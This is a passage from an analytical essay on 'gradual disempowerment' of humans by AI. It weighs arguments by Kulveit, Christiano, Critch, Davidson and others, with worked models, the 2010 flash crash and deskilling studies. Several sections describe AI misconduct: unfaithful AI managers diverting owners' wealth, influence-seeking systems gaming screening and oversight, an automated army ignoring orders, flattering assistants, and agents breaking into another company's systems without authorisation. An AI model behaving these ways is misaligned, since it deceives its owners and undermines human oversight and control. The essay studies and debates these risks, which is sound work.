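The owners might not feel any poorer. If all wealth grew by 5% a year before the leak, the wealth they directed would still grow by 2.9% a year. After 35 years they would have 2.7 times as much as at the start, compared with 5.5 times without the leak. They would lose relative influence while their wealth grew.

People already lose money to human agents through fees and bad advice, and some investment funds openly charge 2% a year. But those fees go to other people, and investors can compare one fund with another. An owner could detect an unfaithful AI manager by comparing its results with those of a faithful one, but this would not work if every available system diverted about the same amount of money.

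Davidson takes this possibility further than Kulveit and colleagues do. As the strongest case against his own view, he imagined a crowded world in which AI systems divert more than 99% of the value they create. He considers the scenario coherent but thinks diversion on that scale is unlikely. He also told Kulveit that AI investment managers would have to be fairly badly misaligned for their owners to lose out.

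The ownership objection refutes the simple claim that people lose economic power because they lose their wages. The rest of the argument depends on whether automated systems manage people's wealth in their interests. Even a small failure to do so would be enough for people to lose economic power if it lasted for decades. This claim is much more specific, and investors and courts could partly check it.

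### How losses in one area could spread

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses of human control over the economy, the state and culture could make one another worse. Companies that gain from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and friendlier laws then bring them more money. If AI systems also shape what people believe, fewer voters may object.

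Attempts to solve a problem in one area may create a problem in another. If the state supported everyone who had lost their wages, they would depend less on employers but more on a government that no longer needed their taxes and could threaten to stop their payments. If the state controlled AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain more power over what citizens knew about their government. Giving voters more power would help against an unresponsive state, but would make the state more vulnerable to whatever influenced them.

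But people can also use their influence in one area to protect their interests in another. Voters who lose their jobs can elect a government that taxes the companies responsible, and owners who dislike what AI does to their children can stop paying for it. Davidson expects human wealth and formal power to hold culture and the state in check for this reason. By Kulveit and colleagues' own account, the economy, culture and the state also start out mostly serving people.

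A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose automation directly reduces people's influence by one point in each of the three areas, and each point lost in one area leads to a further loss of r points in each of the other two. The total loss per area, x, is then 1 + 2rx, so x = 1/(1 − 2r).

| Further loss in each other area (r) | Total loss per area |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 |
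| 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 or more | No limit until influence runs out |

If r is negative, a loss in one area leads people to push back from the others. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if r is positive, and a small loss can grow into a complete one only if r is at least 0.5. Nobody has measured r. The tobacco companies' campaign shows that it can stay positive for decades but can also change, since governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most of the advertising.

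The value of r probably depends on the order in which people lose influence. Workers who lose their wages while their votes still count can use the state to demand a share of the capital. They can do less if the companies automating their work already supply the government's advice and most of the news, because they have then already lost influence over the government and the media, which they would have used to correct the economic loss.

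## Why people might fail to notice or reverse the change

Voters and owners can defend their interests only if they know that something has gone wrong and what to change. Automation can make both hard to find out. People may not understand how a single model works, what many systems do together, or whether the result is good, and each kind of ignorance hinders correction at a different stage.

### What people may not understand

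A machine-learning model can contain billions of numbers but no readable list of reasons for its decisions. If a bank's model turns down good borrowers, the bank may be unable to find the fault inside it. But it can test the model on invented applicants, compare the model's forecasts with later repayments, or return to its previous model. Not knowing how a model works makes repairs slow and clumsy, but people can still replace it if they can see that its results are bad.

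Simple programs can produce baffling results when they interact. Chin and colleagues mention two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs drove the price of one book above $23 million in 2011. One program charged about 1.27 times the other seller's price, and the other charged slightly less than the first, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. Either seller could have explained his own program, and testing one program alone would have revealed nothing wrong. Stopping the increases only required someone to switch off one program. If thousands of programs interact, nobody may know which ones to change, or have the authority to change more than a few.

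A commenter on Clarke's essay expects similar trouble between AI systems, such as one that advises a chief executive and another that advises the regulator. The two systems might influence each other in ways that nobody would recognise as communication. Rohin Shah thinks this is unlikely, because developers will probably train such systems to communicate in ordinary language. Readable messages would help an investigator, but they might not prevent the trouble, since the booksellers' prices were also readable.

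The $23 million figure was obviously absurd. It is harder to judge whether a decade of automation has gone well if incomes have risen and people live longer but have less say in how their city is run. Residents could disagree about that even if they understood every program involved, so better tools for inspecting models would not settle the argument. People who think automation has gone well also have no reason to look for problems.

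### Control as a loop

For Chin and colleagues, control requires a loop of observing, deciding and acting, which can fail at any stage. Their standard example is a thermostat. A faulty thermometer may show a cold room as warm, and a heater that is too weak won't keep the room warm in a blizzard, however accurate the thermometer is. The loop must also run often enough, since a thermostat that checked the temperature once a year would be useless.

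People who cannot tell whether a result is good cannot tell when it needs correcting, like a thermostat with a faulty thermometer. If they don't know how systems interact, they may see the problem clearly but be unable to predict what their own actions will do. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby that a good controller must have a model of whatever it controls.

Under the law of requisite variety, formulated in 1956 by Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. In the simplest case, each disturbance needs a different response to produce the wanted outcome. With D possible disturbances and R responses, the controller then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. For example, a controller with 4 responses to 12 disturbances leaves at least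 3 outcomes possible, at least 2 of them unwanted, and would need 12 responses to get the same outcome every time.

People need fewer responses if one response can deal with many disturbances. For example, turning off the water at the mains stops a leak wherever the pipe has burst.

A controller also has to use the responses it has. A heater whose owner never lets it run at full power is in practice a weaker heater, and an official who may overrule a program but approves everything it recommends in effect has only one response. Responses must also be available in time. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during office hours, so France and Italy had to respond to an incident that happened outside those hours.

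AI can make it harder for people to keep problems under control, either by reducing their capacity to respond, as when they lose skills or dismiss staff, or by creating more problems. Courts, for example, have to deal with fake evidence that is much easier to produce than to check. But people can sometimes reduce the number of problems instead of expanding their capacity to respond. When low-quality papers overwhelmed its moderators, a large online research archive stopped considering computer-science survey papers that had not passed peer review.

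### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case of automated systems producing a result nobody could follow is the American stock market crash of 2010. The programs involved did not use AI. Chin and colleagues describe them as standard algorithms caught in a rapid feedback loop. The two American market regulators gave a similar account in their joint report.

1. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with prices already falling over fears about Greek debt, an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the recent trading volume, whatever the price.
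2. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the investment company's program sold faster.
3. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price stopped falling and began to recover.
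4. Meanwhile, many firms had stopped trading individual shares because their own systems had flagged the sudden movements. With so few real offers left, some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The regulators published this account on 30 September, almost five months after a crash that lasted about half an hour. The company that ran the futures exchange objected that the big sale made up only a small part of the trading. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with helping cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

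In June 2010, before they had explained the previous month's flash crash, regulators approved a rule that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced it with limits on how far a price could move. These circuit breakers work because one response covers many possible causes. They can also create problems. On 24 August 2015, they set off more than 1,200 pauses, which made some funds harder to price.

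The 2010 flash crash supports the worry that people can lose track of what automated systems are doing together. It also shows that people can fix such a problem without fully understanding it, if they can recognise a bad outcome quickly and pausing the systems does little harm. Traders knew what the shares had been worth ten minutes earlier, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades. But nobody could undo ten years of automated lending decisions in a city, and people might disagree about what the city would have looked like without them.

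### Doctors who get used to help

A pause gives people time to step in, but they also need to know how to do the work themselves. The most direct evidence that routine use of AI can weaken such skills comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting growths, looking only at examinations done without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

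If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were missing about a fifth of the cases they would previously have found. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so a different mix of patients or the time of year could explain some of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

A later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway, who together performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

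| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but it almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the examinations. Some of them did very few examinations in the last stage. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the months studied, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

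The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, however. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. All the doctors in both studies had learned to do colonoscopies without AI, so neither study can show what would happen if a profession stopped teaching people to work unaided.

### Reviewers with twice the work

People can also keep their skills but have too little time to use them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer gave the company a year to double the number of code changes completed per engineer. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

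Each reviewer was then handling about twice as many changes as before. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Some of those changes may have needed no comment. But reviewers who approve everything because they have no time to read it will also approve changes that should be rejected.

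He et al. found no sign that the code got worse, since developers reversed or fixed changes no more often than before. The automated reviewers may have been doing the job well, or faults may take longer to appear than the study lasted. The study did not measure whether people understood the code less. It covered a single company that gave its developers unlimited AI tools, and the developers chose when to start using them. The company's own target counted only completed changes, so it could not show a shift in who reviewed the code.

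Evidence from open-source software supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people wrote with AI help were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than a project's core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with public AI projects. Changes with traces of AI use were less likely than others to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when contributors are weighted differently. Human comments per line of code also declined.

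Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls the danger capability masking. Managers see plausible output, conclude that they have replaced the skill behind it, and hire fewer beginners. The loss becomes apparent only when something breaks and too few people know how to repair it. Rohde presents no new data and bases this theory on other people's studies. One of those studies is a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the trial is still evidence that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

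### When people try to turn back

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects that if people notice something is wrong, they will first argue about whether the goals AI systems pursue are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would together work against attempts to fix the problem. Clarke asks why people couldn't stop this in time and how it could lead to lock-in.

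One reason people might not reverse the change is that they would depend on AI. Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will eventually make the future worse. He expects people to modify the grid and attack the research, but not to give up electricity. However, a society can replace its coal plants without losing power. Similarly, dependence on AI would be permanent only if nobody could replace harmful systems with better ones while the work continued.

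Lost skills make it harder to put people back in jobs that AI systems have taken over. Clarke expects that if AI systems did most legal and medical work, governments and universities would close law and medical schools to save money. Firms might also stop training people. Beginners in a human firm learn the business as they work their way up, but a firm made up of AI systems could copy a trained system instead. Outsiders would then have fewer former employees to ask how the firm works.

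Those who profit from the existing arrangement will also defend it. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019, when regulators were considering new rules, and that five oil companies had spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010. Such companies can resist change more easily when people sincerely disagree about whether things are going badly. If AI systems are raising incomes and reported safety, their defenders can cite figures, while critics may have only a sense that life could be better. Competitive pressure also delays a reversal, because whoever changes course first loses the most.

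Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is bleaker. He assumed that intent alignment is harder than he expects, but that society handles AI more competently than he expects. In the story, AI systems design and run factories, choose investments and help to plan wars. People can no longer judge a factory design for themselves, so they rely on measured results and largely automated audits. When something goes wrong, they add better sensors and retrain the systems, and for a long time this works. But the systems are still learning to produce results that look good to the people checking them. The sensors don't show the final failure, and by then people can no longer stop it.

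People argue and delay in the 2019 account, but in the 2021 story they respond diligently and still lose control, because each repair removes the failures they can see and gives them more reason to trust the reports. This outcome requires that people never find a way to fix the cause of the failures, and that none of the failures they catch persuades them to stop building such systems.

### New Zealand and the first farmers

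The closest precedent Clarke finds is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because those without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, and trade made the Māori better off at first. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848, by Clarke's figures, the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British were well established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 they had a large say in the country's future.

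This is a good example of sensible trades adding up to a loss of control. It fits less well with the idea that people lose control without anyone taking it, because the British had their own aims and an army. Many Māori saw what was happening and fought it. The loss has also been partly reversed. Since 1975 a tribunal has examined breaches of the treaty, and governments have returned some land and paid compensation, but the Māori have not regained the position they had in 1769.

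Farming shows how a society can become locked into a change without an opponent forcing it to. Clarke cites the view that early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, with more epidemics and harder physical work, though researchers dispute some of the evidence. Even so, farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours. After a few generations they could not go back, because hunting would not have fed so many people and few of them still knew how. But farming eventually made possible the medicine and plentiful food that most people would now refuse to give up. People living through such a change may be unable to tell whether it will turn out well.

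### Whether slow change leaves enough time

Sceptics reply that slow problems leave time to learn and respond. Two recent cases partly support this. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and it cut back on hiring. Service then got worse in unusual cases, its chief executive admitted that the company had gone too far, and it began hiring people again. In Poland, the drop in doctors' detection rates appeared in records from the first three months after the software arrived, although researchers analysed them only later. In both cases, the harm was visible in information people were already recording, and trained people were still available.

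Clarke is unsure whether a slower change would be safer. He suspects people would have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had come faster. A sudden failure gets attention but may leave no time to respond, while people may ignore a gradual one or never notice it. On balance, he thinks faster progress is probably worse, because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed.

How much time people have to reverse the change depends partly on how long the old skills last. Suppose a profession whose members work for 30 years, with their ages evenly spread, stops training newcomers. If people need 10 years to notice a problem and another 10 to agree on a remedy, a third of the members will still be working and able to teach the next generation. If noticing and agreeing take 30 years, none will still be working, and people will have to relearn the work from books, recordings and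 retired members, or from the AI systems they want to replace.

Political arguments often last thirty years. According to Clarke, scientists did not agree until the 1990s that human emissions were contributing to climate change, and oil companies were still lobbying to weaken European climate laws after 2010. Stock exchanges responded more quickly to the flash crash, introducing the first new circuit breakers about five weeks later, but in that case everyone had seen prices fall and hardly anyone wanted it to happen again.

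## Whether making each system behave well would be enough

Much AI safety research consists of finding systems that might do something their owners don't want, then retraining or restricting them. This resembles the work of prosecutors after the flash crash of 2010, who looked for a culprit while regulators looked for a rule that would contain the next crash whoever caused it. Such research would not be enough to protect people if they could lose their influence even while every system behaved well. Otherwise, gradual disempowerment is mainly another reason to solve intent alignment.

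### Breaking rules and following them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had authorised them to do. About a week later, OpenAI found that its agents were the likely attackers.

No one has identified a rule that the pricing software at German petrol stations broke, but drivers paid more in small markets where every station used it. Testing one station's software alone might not have revealed a problem.

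| | One system misbehaves | Many systems follow the rules |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A system does something its owner forbade or would have forbidden | Each system does its job, but people lose influence over the combined result |
| Does anyone break a rule? | Usually | Often not |
| Would testing one system reveal it? | Often, unless the system behaves differently in tests | Rarely, because the harm depends on the other systems |
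| Who is responsible? | Usually the developer or operator | Many owners, each for a small part |
| What would fix it? | Retraining, restricting or switching off the system | Changing the rules of the market or agency, or easing competitive pressure |

*Why do we need social singularity?* summarises a different distinction, which Kasirzadeh (2025) draws between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt disaster, such as an AI system seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up from less severe harms that weaken a society until it can no longer absorb a shock. In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, harms such as manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually converge until they set off an irreversible collapse.

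This distinction is about how quickly harm arrives, while the table is about whether a system misbehaves. Trading programs that follow their instructions can cause a sudden crash, and a misbehaving system can do a little damage every day for years. Harm that starts slowly can also become sudden, as in the second half of Christiano's essay.

### Systems that seek influence

The first half of *What failure looks like* describes systems that pursue bad proxies, and the second half describes systems that try to gain influence, including control over money, institutions and armies. Christiano compares the influence-seeking systems to corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

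AI systems that seek influence could emerge without anyone asking for them. Training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of acting, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence and understands its situation will do its assigned job well, because good work leads people to use it more widely. It may therefore score as high as a policy that simply pursues the intended goal, in which case training would not filter it out.

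Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. Many goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while only a few match what its developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. If its goal is still imperfect by then, making the system slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as improving the goal would. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He considers it less likely, but possible, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

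Screening might not remove systems that seek influence. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. The people or programs doing the screening therefore have to understand something the screened systems don't. Once AI systems can outthink people, AI would have to do much of the screening, and the screening systems might seek influence too.

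At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly be useful and look harmless. Christiano expects this to change once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. The systems might then gain more from a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could cause a few systems to fail, and each failure would worsen the disruption for the rest. People could also lose control quietly, as when a general gives an order and finds that an automated army ignores it.

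Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned this ending in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He added that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without coordinating especially closely. He thought most leaders today refrain because a coup would get them nothing better than the power they already have.

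Ngo reread the essay and became less confident in the scenario because he found it too vague. Christiano had not said whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from shutting them down one by one. This criticism is fair, since Christiano gives a good reason why such systems might turn against people but says little about how they would win.

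Christiano said the slow part of his story might be short. When Carl Shulman complained that the essay left readers thinking no robot armies were involved, Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of influence. He expected robots to take over perhaps a year or so after things had gone badly wrong, because technology would by then be advancing extremely fast. He still thought people would lose influence first, and that this period would be their last chance to prevent the outcome.

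Intent alignment would prevent this ending, since an influence-seeking system isn't trying to do what its owner wants. But Christiano adds that influence-seeking patterns could develop across an economy as well as inside one computer, as engineers adjust an automated company by trial and error and keep whatever makes it grow. This could happen even if each program in the company passed its own tests.

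### Christiano and Critch on well-behaved companies

Christiano presents the problems in both halves of his essay as the most important ones if people fail to solve intent alignment. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argues that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not stop the process he describes, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society.

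Critch thinks people could explain the production web, his story of automated companies, either by what each agent did or by competitive pressure. The remedy under the first explanation would be to give every agent a strong preference against sidelining people, and under the second, to ease the competition. He considers both remedies arguably necessary but says more work is needed to establish how much competition would be tolerable.

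Christiano replied that the companies in the story seemed misaligned in the ordinary sense. Competition would make them produce and invest a great deal, but it wouldn't determine what they did with the proceeds. A company whose AI served its shareholders could compete just as hard and still pay them. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity, and it would warn the board well before the shortage. Christiano asked Critch to name a decision that an aligned chief executive would make as the company stopped benefiting people.

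In answer, Critch described a board that regularly meets its automated chief executive to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to consult it less. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Other boards do the same. They would all prefer everyone to slow down, but they never reach an agreement, partly because competition law may prevent one. As a result, the AI serves its owners less and less well even though it obeys them at every step.

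This shows how obedient systems could lead a company away from what its owners want. It doesn't show that the drift would go as far as using up the oxygen, because at some point the directors would care more about surviving than about market share. For Critch's story to happen, they would have to miss that point or be unable to stop by the time they reached it.

Kulveit and colleagues' paper led to a similar exchange, in which a supporter imagined two rival teams. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B tells its AI to do the same while keeping people in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, Team A wins, and its people have given up control.

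A critic of the paper answered that Team B's AI, if aligned, could seek power in exactly the same way and defer to people about how to use it. Team B would then have almost a 50% chance of winning. But if alignment were still unsolved, Team B would have to spend time on it. Suppose Team B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind Team A to three months ahead. If it spends a month on alignment, its chance of finishing first falls to a third. If that work has a 50% chance of success, Team B has only a one-in-six chance of winning with an aligned AI.

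In this example, making the AI trustworthy takes a month of work, while keeping people in charge of a trustworthy AI takes almost none. The critic assumed that the month of work would be needed only once. If every new AI system needed another month, careful teams would keep falling behind. Nobody knows whether alignment work will have to be repeated for each future system.

Rohin Shah suggested that Critch's story and Christiano's 2021 story each involve two failures, one of alignment and one of coordination. In his view, neither story would be very plausible if people prevented either failure or made it much less severe. If he is right, good behaviour by each system might be enough, but so might good agreements between the people who use the systems. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment.

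### Honest advisers, voters and courts

The most direct objection to Critch and Kulveit is that people with power would ask AI for advice. If alignment were solved, a president or shareholder could ask an AI whether a plan would leave them powerless and get an honest answer. Shareholders could then vote against the plan, and citizens could vote out a government that ignored such warnings. If a few organisations still went ahead with such plans, the rest of society could take them to court. None of this requires unusual goodwill, because people who like having power would act to keep it.

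Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also recommends giving people AI representatives to look after their interests. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar suggestion in their paper. But in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that representatives would help only a little, because companies and states would have them too. He thinks it would be strange to expect every citizen to have an AI aligned to them while the AI companies and the American government have none.

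A company can already hire better lawyers than most people who sue it. But it still relies on human thinking, so someone with a good case can sometimes outsmart it. Kulveit expects this to become less likely if a citizen's cheap model faces a much stronger one running on far more computing power. Companies also lose information as it passes between employees, whereas their AI systems could share it easily. It would be harder to coordinate millions of personal AI representatives, each acting for a different client.

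Kulveit illustrates this by supposing that individuals now supply 60% of society's capacity for pursuing goals, and companies and states supply 20% each. He invented these figures, and the multipliers that follow are also hypothetical. If AI doubled what each individual could do but made companies and states ten times as effective, individuals' capacity would rise from 60 to 120 and institutions' from 40 to 400. Individuals' share would fall from 60% to 23%, even though each had a useful representative.

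Kulveit concludes that people would also need a state designed to strengthen its citizens. One commenter proposed a similar system, in which the government gives every citizen an equally powerful AI and the AIs debate under fixed rules, like an enormous parliament. Another thought that personal AI representatives might coordinate much better than human negotiators. There is little evidence either way. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of different strengths bargain, but cut almost all of the work for lack of money.

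His reply is more convincing about ordinary citizens than about the people who run institutions. A company with a stronger AI could defeat a customer in court, but as another commenter pointed out, this doesn't explain why the company would ruin its own shareholders. If shareholders and officials keep control, the result is power concentration.

Even they might not get honest advice, or might not act on it. Political leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson imagines companies that could build truthful AI but sell systems that flatter their customers, because flattery sells better. The companies don't want to admit this even to themselves, so their own staff have no truthful AI either. But he thinks this is unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to questions they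 can't check.

Some leaders might also understand the warning and carry on. One of Davidson's critics imagines a leader who accepts a century of wealth and power, after which an AI takes over his domain and does as it likes. An honest adviser could explain this bargain to him without stopping him from making it. As more leaders accept such bargains, the others find it harder to refuse and keep their positions.

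### Aligned in what sense, and to whom

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He therefore treats it as a useful way to think about those two dangers rather than as a separate one. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely, but he says this figure is rough and gives no calculation for it.

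Kulveit disagrees with Davidson's conclusion if "aligned" has its common meaning, which he describes as doing what the developer wants and approves, and resolving conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He accepts the conclusion if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection. An AI aligned in this second sense would sideline people only if they would approve of it on reflection, so the conclusion would follow almost by definition.

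The two also disagree about who the AI would serve. Kulveit expects governments and companies to align their AI to the institution's interests, and he thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. In his view, if an American government AI were aligned to the state, officials would eventually approve whatever it proposed. If it were aligned to the president, the country would move from a republic towards a personal dictatorship, which both citizens and the state would resist.

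Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. The answer to the second question depends on how developers train the AI to pursue those purposes. An AI that learned from the constitution might protect citizens, while one that learned from what had helped a ministry win larger budgets might not.

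Beyond their differences over wording, Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether people who hold formal power can keep real power over institutions that do most of their thinking with AI. Davidson says that even if AI met Kulveit's first standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Kulveit thinks people could still lose their influence at that level of alignment.

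One of Davidson's critics replied that misalignment is a very weak condition to depend on, because today's systems aren't fully aligned. The same critic expected safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones. Competition could then prevent developers from using a solution to alignment even if they had one. Davidson also suggests that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake if AI were well aligned and more competent than people.

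### Whether half-aligned systems could last

Gradual disempowerment differs most from other AI dangers if systems remain slightly misaligned for a long time. Badly misaligned systems might seize power before people gradually lost it, and Davidson thinks the danger would disappear if systems were very well aligned. He suspects that slight misalignment wouldn't last, because people could have millions of AI systems work on alignment for years, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Shulman's objection to the middle of Christiano's story rests on the same idea.

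A simple model with invented numbers shows when the middle ground could last. Let an AI system's misalignment, m, be the percentage of its decisions that its users would reject if they understood them. Each generation of AI helps build the next, whose misalignment is m²/10. If m starts below 10%, each generation is better than the last, and if it starts above 10%, each is worse. Suppose also that commercial pressure, such as customers' taste for flattery, adds two percentage points to the misalignment of every new generation.

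| Generation | No pressure, starting at 9% | No pressure, starting at 11% | With pressure, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 12.1% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 14.6% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Eventually | 0% | 100% | 2.8% |

Without the pressure, a system that starts near the middle ends up at one extreme or the other, as Davidson and Shulman expect. With the pressure, misalignment settles at 2.8% if it starts below about 7.2%, and otherwise keeps growing. If the pressure added more than 2.5 percentage points per generation, misalignment would always grow. A small but lasting fault could matter a great deal. In the earlier calculation about wealth, diverting 2% a year halved people's share in 35 years.

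Davidson and Shulman's argument is stronger if people can remove the causes of misalignment permanently than if competition keeps adding to them. Davidson suggests that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complex, while a shrinking share of the economy goes towards solving it. A commenter replying to Shulman argued that somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so people would have to be able to check their solutions.

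The outcome might also differ between countries. Shulman could imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI systems. The world would then remain divided between states controlled by people and states controlled by AI.

### Whether people would accept it

These arguments all concern how AI systems and their owners would behave, and most include little role for anyone else. This is the main complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences. He argues that gradual scenarios lean towards technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes the dangers worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down.

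Jedlička expects conflict over AI. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on AI. He imagines future societies divided between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it. The split could widen if some people grow close to AI companions while others resent systems that seem to restrict their freedom.

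He also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese government tightly controls its economy and public debate. Disempowerment could therefore advance in one place while another slowed or reversed it.

People could also react before the technology arrives. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, even if its finances are sound. Similarly, the expectation of extremely powerful AI could cause enough conflict or regulation to change how AI develops. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", meaning an abrupt social change caused by people's expectations of a technological breakthrough. If enough people believed a forecast of disempowerment, they might even act to prevent it.

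This usefully corrects accounts in which people do nothing, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. Some gradual scenarios do include opposition. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be poorly directed and that countries that slowed down would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues assume that automated security forces could contain a revolution.

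Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, while employers and governments still need the people who resist. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens the jobs of many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

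## What it would take for human purposes to survive automation

Professionals who organise against AI may be defending several things at once, such as their work, their role in making decisions, a society that gives people what they value, and their freedom to change their minds about what is valuable. Automation could take away some of these and leave the others.

### A city budget and four kinds of survival

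Imagine a city that hands its budget to an AI system its residents trust. Every year the system surveys the residents, forecasts the cost of each service and spends the money. The system is honest, and nobody has tampered with it. Taxes fall, the streets get cleaner, and most residents say they are satisfied.

Suppose a town has automated its budget. Accountants no longer prepare it and the council no longer decides what goes in it, but the results still match what residents value, perhaps better than when councillors traded favours. It is less clear whether residents can still revise what they value.

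Suppose the city has one swimming pool. Few people swim on winter evenings, so the system closes it then. Fewer children take lessons, demand falls further, and the system cuts the hours again. After twenty years it closes the pool, and hardly anyone minds. The system has followed the survey every year, but its earlier decisions helped shape the answers.

| Who runs the budget | People do the work | People decide | Results match what people value | People can revise what they value |
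|---|---|---|---|---|
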